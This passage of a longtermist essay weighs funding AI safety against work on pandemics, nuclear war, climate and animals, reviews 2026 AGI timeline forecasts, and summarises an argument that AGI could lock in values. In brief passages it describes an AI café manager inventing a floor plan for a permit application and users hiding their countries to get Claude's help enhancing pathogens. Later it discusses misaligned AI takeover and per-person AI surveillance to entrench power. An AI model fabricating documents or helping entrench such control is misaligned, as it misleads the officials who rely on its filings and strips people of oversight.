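The trial is reassuring about the models of mid-2025, but newer models are considerably better. An analysis by SecureBio and RAND, listed in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*, found that the models had often given the novices wrong advice. Better models could correct that, but they might do less to make up for a novice's lack of manual skill. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* found that on tasks done entirely at a computer, novices with AI did better than novices with only the internet, and sometimes better than experts.

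Researchers at Stanford and the Arc Institute have used AI to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the genomes produced working viruses, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. People are also trying to misuse AI. *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026) describes five cases disclosed by Anthropic in which users hid their countries while asking its model Claude to help enhance pathogens or toxins.

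These estimates can change the earlier comparison with AI. That comparison used Ord's figures and Coefficient Giving's 2026 budgets, and it assumed that AI resets pandemic risk after ten years. The table shows the result if AI also multiplies pandemic risk during those ten years. It assumes that AI raises the risk of existential pandemics by the same factor as the risk of the much smaller epidemics the forecasters considered, but nobody has shown this.

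| Effect of AI on pandemic risk before the reset | AI risk as a multiple of pandemic risk | Good done by the next dollar on AI, relative to pandemics |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 4.5 |
| Doubles it | 15 | 2.25 |
| Multiplies it by five | 6 | 0.9 |

A fivefold increase would put pandemics slightly ahead of AI, even if AI later made all pandemic work unnecessary. A doubling would leave AI well ahead. The laboratory trial makes the smaller increase more credible for now, but both are within the range of expert opinion.

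Much of the useful work also brings benefits soon. The United States has introduced new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, which start to work as soon as suppliers follow them. Researchers at RAND recommend several layers of protection, including restricting access to dangerous tools, screening orders for ingredients and detecting misuse. RAND's podcast *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026) presents the strategy as a way to reduce misuse while preserving legitimate research. Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic.

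Strengthening health systems takes longer. When Greaves and Tarsney wrote, more than half of countries fell short of the minimum international standards. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie argued that bringing every country up to those standards would save more lives per dollar than malaria nets, even counting only the reduced risk of extinction, and Greaves and Tarsney found the argument convincing. Such a programme might not finish before an early AI transition, but each country that improved would benefit at once.

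Safeguards that stop a chatbot from helping with a bioweapon are both AI work and pandemic work, and so is the British laboratory. A donor who cares about results doesn't need to decide which label fits.

### Nuclear war

Nuclear arms treaties have weakened while AI has advanced. New START, the last agreement limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 with no successor. In May, a conference to review the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without agreement, according to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026). France plans to enlarge its arsenal. China is expanding its own faster than any other country and has about 620 warheads, according to a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimate reported in Anadolu's *81 years after first atomic test, AI increases nuclear risks* (2026).

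AI could make a nuclear crisis more dangerous by giving leaders less time to decide. Software that gathers reports from satellites and sensors may also produce a false warning that appears certain, and officials may trust it too readily. Some American and Russian missiles can launch within minutes of a suspected attack, so there might not be time to correct a mistake.

Rivalry over AI itself could be more dangerous. Nuclear deterrence depends on a secure second strike, the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with devastating force. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that a large lead in AI could weaken this ability. A country that could find and destroy its enemy's weapons might be tempted to strike first. A Lawfare article suggests that a country with AGI might also want to attack its rivals before they built their own, although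 the rivals' nuclear weapons could deter it.

Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, are more sceptical. They told Rodriguez in an 80,000 Hours interview that AI may improve targeting, but that physics and countermeasures limit the improvement. As long as a country can retaliate, even a rival with a huge lead in AI cannot fully impose its will on it.

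Either view gives a reason to keep working on nuclear risk. If Pimpale is right, the danger rises in the years before the transition, when today's work can still reduce it. If Winter-Levy and Lalwani are right, nuclear arsenals will probably still matter after AGI arrives, so the risk would continue. Their view also complicates the aim of disarmament, because weapons that could end civilisation might help stop the first country with AGI from dominating everyone else.

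Two governments could set up a nuclear crisis hotline in months, while a major nuclear treaty can take many years. Perry World House sees an opportunity for agreements about AI in nuclear forces, because concern about AI has already produced modest cooperation. It also argues that the pace of military AI adoption matters most for such agreements, and that this pace is slow. An agreement reached now would then stay useful for years. But if a century of progress happens in a decade, as MacAskill describes, the agreement would be useful for a much shorter time, unless armies and ministries adopt new technology long after laboratories develop it.

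Private funding for nuclear issues has shrunk. The MacArthur Foundation provided about half of all philanthropic money for the field before it left in 2023. The forecasting question *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues* gives totals of $83.7 million for 2018 and $27.2 million for 2021, but another count puts the 2018 total at $51.9 million, so the size of the fall is uncertain. After MacArthur left, a group of funders launched a consortium with $10.2 million to give away over two years (Axios, *Carnegie consortium commits $10.2 million to decipher nuke risks*, 2025). Its first open round drew nearly 500 applications and funded 12, with $5.44 million in total (Carnegie Corporation of New York, *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards*, 2026). Many of the rejected projects may have been weak, but with more than 97% of applications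 rejected, some good ones probably remain unfunded.

Ord's estimates put the risk from AI at a hundred times the risk from nuclear war. Nuclear work is more neglected, which narrows AI's lead but doesn't remove it. If nuclear philanthropy were still $27.2 million, and returns diminished as in the comparison with pandemics, the next dollar would do about 2.7 times as much good on AI as on nuclear work. With a reset after ten years, it would do 27 times as much. Without a reset, the two would be equal if the true nuclear risk over the century were about 1 in 370 instead of Ord's 1 in 1,000, which is a small difference for an estimate that rests on judgement. However, governments also spend heavily on nuclear security, and counting that money would make the field look less neglected.

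### Climate change

The undercutting arguments apply most strongly to climate work because its benefits come late. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for a very long time, so cutting emissions today prevents damage spread over centuries.

Suppose, as a rough illustration, that the damage prevented by an emissions cut grows steadily from zero today until 2100. If transformative AI arrives in 2038, Ord's median date, less than 3% of the total benefit comes before then. If we use the same chances as before that AI solves the problem or makes it moot, the emissions cut keeps 32% of its value. Nearly all of that 32% depends on climate change still being a problem after AI arrives, and on human action today still making a difference to it.

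Work on climate change might still be worthwhile even if transformative AI comes soon. AI could design better batteries or cheaper ways to remove carbon from the air, but people would still have to build the equipment, and governments would have to pay for it or require it. Ord's timelines also leave roughly a one-in-ten chance that transformative AI is more than a century away. In that case, cutting emissions would do all the good this century that its supporters expected.

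Some climate work, such as flood defences and warning systems, protects people within a few years. Climate change may also already be affecting other risks. Gryazin and Marinova (2026), in *Climate change exacerbates nuclear risks in the Arctic*, argue that it is changing the physical conditions in which nuclear forces operate there, while the institutions that could manage the danger are fragmented. Clatterbuck and a co-author suggest, more speculatively, that progress on climate could make countries more prosperous and cooperative, which would help them manage AI. Both links give a longtermist some reason to value climate work before the transition. But someone who wanted to ease Arctic tensions or improve cooperation over AI would probably start with diplomacy.

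Ord estimated that climate change and nuclear war pose the same existential risk, but governments and companies already spend enormous sums on climate change. For a donor concerned with the distant future, general work on emissions therefore seems harder to defend than work on pandemics or nuclear weapons. The case for emissions work is stronger for someone who cares about people alive over the next few decades, or who expects AI to change the world slowly.

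### Institutions and moral values

Better institutions and values could improve the transition to transformative AI, or last through it and shape what follows.

The first requires only that the work finish in time. Greaves and Tarsney argue that better forecasting would give people earlier and clearer warning about when AGI will arrive and who will build it, and they consider forecasting quite neglected. Better education and wiser decisions by powerful institutions should also reduce existential risks, but many governments and foundations already pursue those aims, so a new donor may add little. Education is also slow, because children who start school in 2027 will still be too young to advise governments in 2037.

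Lasting moral change is harder to achieve. Greaves and Tarsney note that talented people have tried for thousands of years to change human values and institutions, in hundreds of competing directions. They also see no clear mechanism that would make a moral improvement last, and remain very uncertain whether such work belongs among a longtermist's priorities. However, if values are locked in around the arrival of AGI, that could make an improvement last.

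Clatterbuck and a co-author think this possibility makes research on values more urgent, because people can't give AI systems good values without some idea of what those are. For animals, that could mean putting evidence about their capacity to suffer into the text companies use to train AI, and persuading the people who control AI to take that evidence seriously.

Two researchers who work mainly on AI examined this idea for an animal charity and were doubtful. Companies may train future systems by entirely different methods, or remove a concern for animals if it annoys customers. Even if the concern lasted, competition between AI systems might matter more than their values, much as market competition now makes it hard for kind farmers to stay in business. The concern could also backfire. Farmed animals may disappear for economic reasons, as oxen did when tractors replaced them, but an AI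 system with fixed ideas about how to treat hens well might keep open farms that would otherwise have closed.

The researchers were more hopeful about preventing bad rules from becoming permanent. The US Department of Agriculture, for example, buys surplus farm products. If a law like that survived the transition and AI systems enforced it, farms could keep raising animals that nobody wanted to eat. The researchers found no specific opportunity ready for large donations, but they had spent only about three days looking.

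Success in AI safety may not protect animals. *Reflections on AI Safety vs. AI x Animals without a clear conclusion* suggests that most futures that go fairly well for people would go badly for animals. If so, someone who gives great weight to animals has a reason to support this work that someone concerned only with human survival lacks.

### The dispute over quick results for animals

Animal advocates have debated how soon their projects produce benefits in more practical detail than most groups, because the timing varies so much between projects. Stunning shrimp before slaughter reduces suffering almost at once, while research on wild animal welfare may take fifteen years or more to produce anything useful.

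The two AI researchers recommended heavily discounting any ordinary project that takes ten years or longer. They suggested a discount of about 10% for each year of delay, to allow for the chance that AI has made the project obsolete. They applied a similar discount to a charity in Poland that persuades companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens. The charity's own evaluation estimated that the companies' promises would stay relevant for a median of 37 years, compared with 9 years in the researchers' version.

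One reader thought this went too far and described six possible worlds in 2050. In three of them, McDonald's promise to avoid eggs from caged hens no longer mattered, because people had vanished, changed what they ate or lost interest in the restaurant. The company and its promise survived in the other three, which the reader saw no reason to treat as almost impossible. One of the researchers answered that even futures that sound fairly normal will probably be stranger than people imagine, and that nobody should assume by default that a promise will keep its value.

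Another advocate guessed that AI raises the value of quick projects relative to slower ones by a factor of about three or four. The advocate gave no calculation, but the guess is consistent with the 10% annual discount. At that rate, a project is worth about a third as much if it produces its results ten years later, and about a quarter as much if it produces them thirteen years later.

A factor of four would change many close decisions, but it would not rule out a slow project that previously looked ten times as good as a quick one. The same advocate pointed out that slow projects were already fragile, since funding, political support and stable institutions must all last for years, and AI adds another risk. A large funder might still want to keep funding a small field in case the transition comes late, because rebuilding it from nothing would be expensive.

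Others expect some animal work to do more good later. If AI produces substitutes that match meat on taste and price, campaigns to change what people eat should become much easier. That is a reason to start working now on the regulations and public trust that the new products will need. The argument depends on AI helping meat substitutes more than it helps factory farms, and one reader thought nobody had shown that it will.

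### How many priorities the argument supports

AI may be the best use of the next dollar without being the best use of the whole next billion. Greaves and Tarsney distinguish minimal from expansive longtermism. Under the minimal version, a few important decision-makers should spend considerably more on risks from new technology. The expansive version is the view that effects on the distant future should guide nearly every decision and the use of a large share of the world's resources. They argue that the standard case supports only the minimal version, which is compatible with spending less than 2% of the world's income on these risks.

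How much to spend depends on how fast returns diminish. Greaves and Tarsney consider a model with logarithmic returns, in which each doubling of spending does the same amount of extra good. The good done by one more dollar is then inversely proportional to current spending.

In their example, the world spends 0.001% of its income, about $1 billion a year, on reducing existential risk. An extra dollar spent this way does ten times as much good as a dollar given to someone living on $500 a year. If risk spending grew tenfold, to 0.01% of world income, an extra dollar would do equal good in either use. Giving everyone in the world $500 would take 4% of world income, 400 times that risk spending. The best division therefore keeps consumption at 400 times risk spending, which means spending about 0.25% of world income on reducing risk.

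If the next dollar spent on risk instead did 10,000 times as much good, the same calculation would put the best share at about 71%. Greaves and Tarsney think reasonable longtermists hold views across this whole range, mainly because they disagree about how large the future will be.

The model also gives a way to divide a budget among risks. If each doubling of spending removes the same share of every risk, the best budget for each field is proportional to the size of its risk. The table uses Ord's estimates of the risks from AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war, and covers spending on the three fields from all sources.

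| Assumption | AI | Engineered pandemics | Nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord's risks over the century | 74% | 25% | 0.7% |
| AI resets the other risks after ten years | 97% | 3% | 0.1% |
| The same, but AI first makes pandemics five times as likely | 86% | 14% | 0.1% |

In every row, AI gets most of the money but not all of it. Coefficient Giving's 2026 spending on AI and biosecurity is split about 87% to 13%, close to the last row, although there is no sign that the funder used this calculation. A small donor does the most good by giving to whichever field is furthest below its best share, rather than by copying these percentages, because other people have already spent most of the money.

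Assuming equal returns gives AI too large a share if its problems are harder to solve than those of other fields. If doubling each field's budget cut pandemic risk by twice the percentage that it cut AI risk, pandemics would get 40% in the first row instead of 25%.

Moral values and institutions have no column because nobody has a comparable estimate for them. Greaves and Tarsney think it is nearly impossible to give one that is even remotely objective. They also note that deciding to leave such work out relies on equally subjective probabilities, though they see some reason to be conservative when there is so little evidence.

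## How soon transformative AI may arrive

Many of the comparisons so far assumed that AI transforms the world in exactly ten years. No forecaster is that precise, and forecasters are often predicting different events.

### Which milestone sets the deadline

AI could automate AI research years before it can do most other work as well as people, and it could reach that point years before the economy changes much. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, defines "minimal AGI" as AI that could do the mental work most people typically do, and "full AGI" as AI that could also do what only exceptional people manage, such as developing new scientific theories. He expects full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*.

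A plan's deadline depends on which event would end its usefulness. A course that trains AI safety researchers loses most of its value once AI does safety research better than the graduates can. A malaria charity can remain useful long after that, until AI has changed medicine or incomes in the countries where the charity works.

Ord forecasts when AI will be powerful enough to take over if it were misaligned, and will be doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. He chose this milestone because plans that mature after it will probably suffer serious disruption. One reader objected that the two changes could come at different times, and that people might argue for years about whether AI could take over. Ord agreed, but thought a more sharply defined milestone would be less useful for planning. For example, someone who forecasts when AI could do 99% of remote jobs still has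 to work out how that date relates to the deadline for making AI safe. They may also struggle to predict whether the law will reserve the last 1% of jobs for people.

A writer in the newsletter Multiplier suggests asking instead when people will make the most important decisions about AI. People have probably made some of those decisions already. Others, such as how to use AI to improve or expand civilisation, would come after people had survived the most dangerous period. Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, endorsed a rough division in which decisions made before 2029 account for 15% of the total importance, those in 2029–2032 for 25%, those in 2033–2036 for 20% and later ones for 40%. On those figures, the total reaches half around the end of 2034, almost four years after Greenblatt's median date for the automation of AI research.

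### What forecasters expected in 2026

The most detailed recent forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very rapid progress. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) each estimated when an "automated coder" would exist, which they define as AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code.

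Legg said in September that he was still comfortable with a 50% chance of minimal AGI by 2028, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in October that AGI could arrive in two to three years, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, expects it to arrive much later.

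| Forecaster and date | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | Automated coder | 10% by January 2027, 50% by November 2027, 90% by April 2030 |
| Halstead, August 2026 | Automated coder | 10% by January 2027, 50% by January 2029, 90% by January 2050 |
| Lifland, August 2026 | Automated coder | 10% by June 2027, 50% by January 2030, 90% by October 2070 |
| Greenblatt, March 2026 | Full automation of AI research | 25% by September 2028, 50% by March 2031 |
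| Legg, September 2026 | Minimal AGI | 50% by 2028 |
| Hassabis, October 2026 | AGI | Two to three years |
| Kokotajlo, early 2026 | AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Likeliest year 2028, median 2030, 80% range from 2027 to after 2050 |
| Ord, early 2026 | Transformative AI | Median 2038, 80% range from 3 to 100 years |
| Erdil, 2025 | Full automation of remote work | Median 2045 |

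The August forecasts assume that AI companies go as fast as is technically possible. Any deliberate slowdown would make the real dates later.

During 2026, several of these people moved their dates much earlier. Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder went from late 2029 at the start of the year to mid-2028 by April, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). By August it was two years earlier than in January. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt raised his estimate of the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%, but warned that such guesses were unstable.

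Hassabis changed his estimate the most: in December 2025 he thought AGI was five to ten years away, and in May 2026 he said around 2030. He has also acknowledged choosing some of his urgent language to make governments and the public take the technology seriously, so his dates are not purely forecasts.

In the blog post *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, Marcus (2026), a long-standing critic of the AI industry, sides with Hassabis's slower estimate. In January, Hassabis had said that AGI must be able to do everything human minds can, including what Einstein did in physics and Picasso did in art, and that existing systems were nowhere near this. Marcus accepts that definition and expects no AGI this decade. His forecast differs from Legg's partly because they define AGI differently, since a system could pass Legg's test for minimal AGI without being able to do what Picasso did.

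### How the earliest dates are worked out

Lifland and colleagues' simplest method starts from coding uplift, U, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. An uplift of 2 means that they work twice as fast. The method assumes that U − 1 doubles every d months, so the number of months until an automated coder is

T = d × log₂((U_AC − 1) / (U_now − 1)).

Kokotajlo's median guesses are an uplift of 2 now, an uplift of 20 for an automated coder, and a doubling time of five months. Under those guesses, an automated coder is 5 × log₂ 19, or about 21, months away, which gives May 2028.

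The present uplift is uncertain. A METR study put it between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thinks this is too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. A survey of Anthropic's staff gave an average of 4. With the other guesses unchanged, an uplift of 1.2 gives a date of May 2029, and an uplift of 4 gives September 2027. Doubling d to ten months gives early 2030. Modest changes to these numbers therefore don't move the date far beyond 2030, so a sceptic who expects a much later date has to argue that the trend will break before four more doublings.

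Two other methods, which extrapolate AI companies' revenue and the length of the tasks AI can complete, gave similar dates. This made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. But the same three people chose the inputs for all the methods, and they concede in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that they may have leaned unconsciously towards dates they already believed. Halstead thought the model was too confident and lowered its probability of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%. Lifland also moved the date later to allow for unnoticed mistakes, as he had with an earlier model, and he had come to think that earlier adjustment was right.

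### What AI achieved in 2026

Wiblin (2026) reviewed the evidence up to July in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast. The clearest progress was in software. METR estimates how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that AI completes half the time. This task length doubled about every seven months until mid-2024 and about every four months afterwards. Early in 2026, a forecaster predicted that it would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, but decided a month later that this was too low (*I underestimated AI capabilities again*). By July the best models often completed tasks that take a person 12 to 24 hours, and METR no longer had enough harder tasks to measure them properly.

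These are mostly well-specified programming tasks, at which AI is unusually good because a computer can check the results and companies can train models on the answers. The people METR compares AI with are also new to the software, and a company's own engineers might finish some of the tasks in a tenth of the time. For tasks of the length that models complete half the time, METR's rule of thumb is that models always complete a third, sometimes complete another third, and never complete the rest, which is too unreliable for a company to replace its engineers with them.

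AI was also doing more AI research. Anthropic reported that its model Claude wrote 80% of the code the company merged, and that each employee was producing eight times as much code as 18 months earlier. Choosing what to study was harder for the models. Claude suggested a better direction 64% of the time when Anthropic's researchers thought they had chosen a poor one, but only 20% of the time when they thought they had chosen well. AI systems judged which direction was better in both cases.

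Faster coding may not speed up research much if companies still have to wait for computer chips to run their experiments. Wiblin notes that Anthropic's research staff grew from tens to thousands without research speeding up dramatically. The comparison is imperfect because problems probably became harder as the company grew, but it is a reason to doubt that adding a million AI researchers would make research a thousand times faster.

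In May, an OpenAI model disproved a well-known conjecture about how many pairs of points can lie exactly one unit apart. It used a technique from another branch of mathematics and worked through an approach that one mathematician had abandoned as too laborious. In July, Wiblin was unsure what to make of the result and a little surprised that AI had not done more in mathematics. AI systems have since solved more famous problems, so that doubt is out of date. But he already expected AI to become superhuman at mathematics, where computers can check much of the work, and thought that AI's performance on messier work would be better evidence of how close AGI was.

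The evidence on messy work was much weaker. The company Andon Labs put AI in charge of a café in Stockholm and a shop in San Francisco. The café's AI manager hired two baristas and dealt with Swedish bureaucracy, but it also invented a floor plan for a permit application and ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen that could not cook them. The café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months, although many cafés run by people also fail. On a test made up of a month's work in fields such as product management, the best model fully completed about 3% of the tasks. Newer models have since come out, and none of these tests can show whether AI is catching up faster on messy or tidy work.

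AI's performance on ordinary office tasks seems to be rising steadily. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) used thousands of workers' judgements of AI's output to estimate how often it succeeds. On text-based tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the success rate rose from roughly 60% in mid-2024 to over 70% by the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, by 2030 AI will do most text-based tasks to a minimally acceptable standard 88% to 97% of the time. It could still fail many times in a job that consists of hundreds of such tasks.

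Wiblin brought his expected date for AGI forward by about a year. He thinks fully automated AI research is plausible in 2028 but could also take until the mid-2030s. It could take longer because training on tasks with checkable answers may do little to improve other skills. Also, by 2030 the AI industry will be using a huge share of the world's chips, so it will no longer be able to grow by taking supplies from makers of phones and games consoles.

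### The case for slow change

Even if AI research advances quickly, the rest of the world might change more slowly. Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity, which took decades to change the economy after scientists understood it, because people had to invent useful products, buy them and reorganise factories around them. They call AI a "normal" technology, by which they mean that it can still be transformative but shouldn't be treated as a separate species or expected to transform society overnight. A 2025 essay listed on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, argues that AI won't have sudden effects when it reaches some threshold of ability.

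Narayanan still held this view in July 2026, but with an important exception. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) argued that the framework is right unless there is a break with the past, such as AI rapidly and repeatedly improving itself. He takes that possibility seriously, but thinks nothing a company achieves in a laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work.

Surveys of employers give him some support. The Indian Express' *Tech leaders are all in on AI. The public, not so much* (2026) cites one from the National Bureau of Economic Research in which 80% of firms said AI had made no difference to their productivity or employment. It also quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, calling the spread of AI "surprisingly slow". But Wiblin points out that Anthropic was earning at a rate of $47 billion a year by May, which is hard to explain if its customers find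 AI useless. A few kinds of firm could be buying a great deal of AI while most have barely changed.

Narayanan's argument works better against early economic transformation than against early danger. A hospital may take ten years to adopt a new system, but an AI company can use its own models the day it finishes training them, and an army might also move faster than a hospital. Someone could accept everything Narayanan says about ordinary firms and still fear an AI takeover in 2030. To rule out a takeover that early, they would need a further reason to think that automated AI research will not produce the break he allows for.

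Erdil's median forecast of 2045 also leaves decades for AI to develop, but he too now expects full automation of remote work sooner than he did in 2023.

Interest rates provide a different argument, which a group of economists made in 2023. People who expect to be much richer soon, or dead, have less reason to save. If investors expected transformative AI within about ten years, they would therefore save less and borrow more, and long-term interest rates would be high. The economists saw no sign of this and concluded that markets gave early transformative AI a very low probability. A standard formula shows how large the effect should be:

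r = ρ + θg.

Here r is the interest rate after inflation, g is the growth rate of people's consumption, and θ measures how quickly extra money loses value to them as they get richer. ρ measures their impatience, including the chance that they will die before spending their savings. If ρ is 1% and θ is 1, growth of 2% a year implies an interest rate of 3%, and growth of 30% implies 31%. A 5% yearly risk of extinction would add five percentage points to the interest rate.

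Critics replied that prices can reflect only what traders have thought about, and that in 2023 hardly any had considered explosive growth or extinction. They noted that stock markets were slow to react to the coronavirus in early 2020, when the danger was public and much easier to understand. They also argued that the few investors who expected early transformative AI controlled too little money to move interest rates. Defenders answered that anyone who holds that belief can profit by borrowing cheaply now, so if markets use public information well, the opportunity should already have disappeared.

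Traders now think about AI. An index of American software companies fell 15% in January 2026 because investors feared that AI would replace the companies' products. But investors can expect software firms to lose customers without having a view on whether the whole economy will grow by 30% a year. The argument is some evidence against near-certainty that transformative AI will arrive soon, and it should carry the most weight with people who trust markets to predict unprecedented events.

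### Ord's case for broad timelines

For two reasons, Ord thinks most people should spread their probability over a wide range of dates instead of choosing between short and long timelines.

The first is that well-informed people disagree. Someone who is confident in a narrow range of dates must believe that equally capable people who predict other dates are very unlikely to understand the question better. Ord points out that when two such people disagree, the other one is right about half the time. The forecasters also come from different fields, and no single person is well placed to judge all their evidence.

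His second reason is that the forecasters are less certain than their reputations suggest. When Ord wrote, Kokotajlo gave expert-level AI a 28% chance of arriving during the current American presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after that, and 24% later still. The median of 2030 shows almost none of this spread. Ord thinks that many disputes about timelines arise because people describe different parts of similar distributions. Someone who says that AI could transform the world within three years and someone who says that it will more likely take ten to twenty can both be right.

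The August forecasts strengthen Ord's first reason and weaken his second. Kokotajlo's 80% range for an automated coder now spans just over three years. The ranges of Lifland and Halstead, who work with Kokotajlo and helped to build the same model, span about 43 and 23 years. Outsiders have no obvious reason to trust one of the three over the other two, and an equal mixture of their forecasts gives roughly a two-thirds chance of an automated coder by January 2030.

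Broad timelines should still change with the evidence. Over five years, forecasts on the prediction site Metaculus went from putting AGI about 50 years away to about five. Before ChatGPT, people with "short" timelines expected AGI in 10 to 20 years, which many now consider long. Ord's range of 3 to 100 years included most of the forecasts that followed it in 2026. But almost any new evidence would be consistent with a range that wide, so how the probability is distributed within it matters more than its endpoints. Ord gave about a 1 in 5 chance of transformative AI within five years. After the results of 2026, a reader who shares his general outlook might reasonably give a higher probability.

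### How much certainty the argument needs

Premise 1 is only that transformative AI may well arrive soon. Suppose an AI safety project does good only if transformative AI arrives within five years. On Ord's estimate, the project has a fifth of the value it would have if arrival by then were certain. Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate was that AI safety is 4,000 times as good as malaria nets. For this project, the figure would fall to 800 times, or to 40 times for someone who gave the early date only a 1% chance. The date matters less here than whether the project works at all, because estimates of that differ by much larger factors.

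The claim that AI makes other work pointless requires far more confidence in its early arrival than these forecasts support. On Ord's figures, a five-year project in another field has an 80% chance of finishing before transformative AI arrives. Even Kokotajlo's forecast from early 2026 gave a 37% chance that expert-level AI would not exist by January 2033, which would allow more than six years for other work. On either forecast, needing until 2032 is not enough reason to dismiss a project. How to divide effort between early-arrival and late-arrival scenarios is a separate question.

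## Whether choices made around the arrival of AGI would last

Premise 2 is that the arrival of transformative AI will settle lasting features of the future. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) make the most detailed case that AGI would at least make this technically possible.

They define a feature of the future as locked in once far fewer long-run outcomes remain likely for it than before. Human extinction would be one example. Another would be independent groups sending settlers into space in so many directions that the groups could never coordinate again, even if each kept changing.

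They worry most about global value lock-in, which greatly narrows the range of values that powerful actors might end up with. After lock-in, these actors all hold values from that smaller set and are very unlikely to adopt any from outside it. Lock-in need not last forever, since it could end if, for instance, an alien civilisation arrived after a billion years.

In *The Precipice*, Ord instead described lock-in as making key aspects of the future almost impossible to change. Finnveden and colleagues avoid that wording because it raises the question of who must be unable to change them. AI systems designed to dislike a reform might be able to make it but never do so. Finnveden and colleagues admit that their own definition also has a drawback, because it treats a ruler's hasty decision and a society's settled conclusion after centuries of thought as the same kind of event.

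### How an institution could keep its goals

The argument has four steps. It assumes AI that can do every relevant task at least as well and as cheaply as a person.

An institution with AGI could preserve its goals by storing a whole mind and consulting it about cases that its founders never imagined. The mind might be a digital copy of a human brain, or an AI system that had discussed the institution's purpose with the founders at length. Writing preserves much less of what people thought, so nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a moral problem that new technology has created.

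Computer memory sometimes fails, so the institution would keep several copies of each bit and regularly reset them all to the majority value. If a copy has probability p of flipping on a given day, and there are N copies (an odd number), the chance that a majority flip on the same day is about

C(N, k) × p^k, where k = (N + 1) / 2

and C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k copies from N. Finnveden and colleagues refer readers to a calculation that takes p as 1.5 × 10^-11, a rough figure for ordinary computer memory. The table applies it to a petabyte, or a million gigabytes, kept for a billion years with daily resets.

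| Copies of each bit | Expected damage after a billion years |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99.6% of bits have flipped at least once |
| 3 | About 2 million wrong bits |
| 5 | A 1 in 10,000 chance of even one wrong bit |

An earthquake could destroy all five copies at once, so the institution would also need several sites. Keeping five copies at each of five sites would take 25 times the original storage. That is trivial if the institution is storing a few crucial minds, but a heavy burden if it is storing everything a civilisation records.

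**Aligning the AI systems.** The institution also needs AI systems that pursue the stored goal. Nobody has solved this alignment problem, but Finnveden and colleagues think an easier version would be enough. The institution could rely on human-level systems, so nobody would have to align a superintelligence. A dominant institution could also ban rival systems, which would let it use slow and expensive methods to check its own. And the systems' values could differ somewhat from the founders', since the alternative is to hand power to many generations of descendants whose values might differ more.

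**Preventing drift.** An AI system can still change its views as it learns, even if the original is stored perfectly. For important decisions, the institution could start several fresh copies of the original mind, brief them in different ways and compare their answers. It could also reset its working systems often and have less experienced copies supervise those that had learned more. If an argument kept turning its systems against the founding goal, the institution could keep them from encountering it. At the extreme, it could halt philosophy, or all technological progress.

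These checks work best against random changes. If every copy has the same flaw in its reasoning, an argument that exploits the flaw will persuade the fresh copies too, and a majority vote will not reveal the mistake.

**Surviving attack and disaster.** Ord puts the chance that a natural disaster destroys civilisation this century at about 1 in 10,000. The most likely of these disasters would do their damage by filling the air with dust and blocking the sun. AI systems running on nuclear power could survive that.

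Human opponents are a greater danger, and here the argument depends on the assumption that the institution starts with uncontested military and economic dominance. It could then build more loyal AI systems than there are people and, if necessary, assign one to watch each person. In 2022, chips with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour to rent, or $88,000 for a year of constant surveillance. Computing prices have fallen between sixfold and 300-fold per decade. If that trend continued, the yearly cost would be between $300 and $15,000 after ten years. Less surveillance might be enough, because the institution would mainly need to stop people from building weapons of worldwide destruction, forming a rival power, or leaving for parts of space it did not control.

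### What the argument assumes

The whole argument holds only if:

- someone solves this easier alignment problem before misaligned AI takes over;
- one institution, or an alliance, becomes dominant and wants to stay so;
- no stronger rival arrives from outside, such as an alien civilisation;
- institutions that start with different values do not all reason their way to the same ones.

Finnveden and colleagues think the parts of their argument about storage and defence are solid. They are less sure about alignment and drift, because they cannot show that they have found every source of drift. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years. They are especially confident that one could remain stable for millions of years on Earth, because a society willing to stagnate could do so.

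If the first assumption fails and alignment is not solved, they expect misaligned AI systems to rule. Ordinary politics would then not continue, and AI rule might still determine the long-run future, but they do not examine whether it would be stable.

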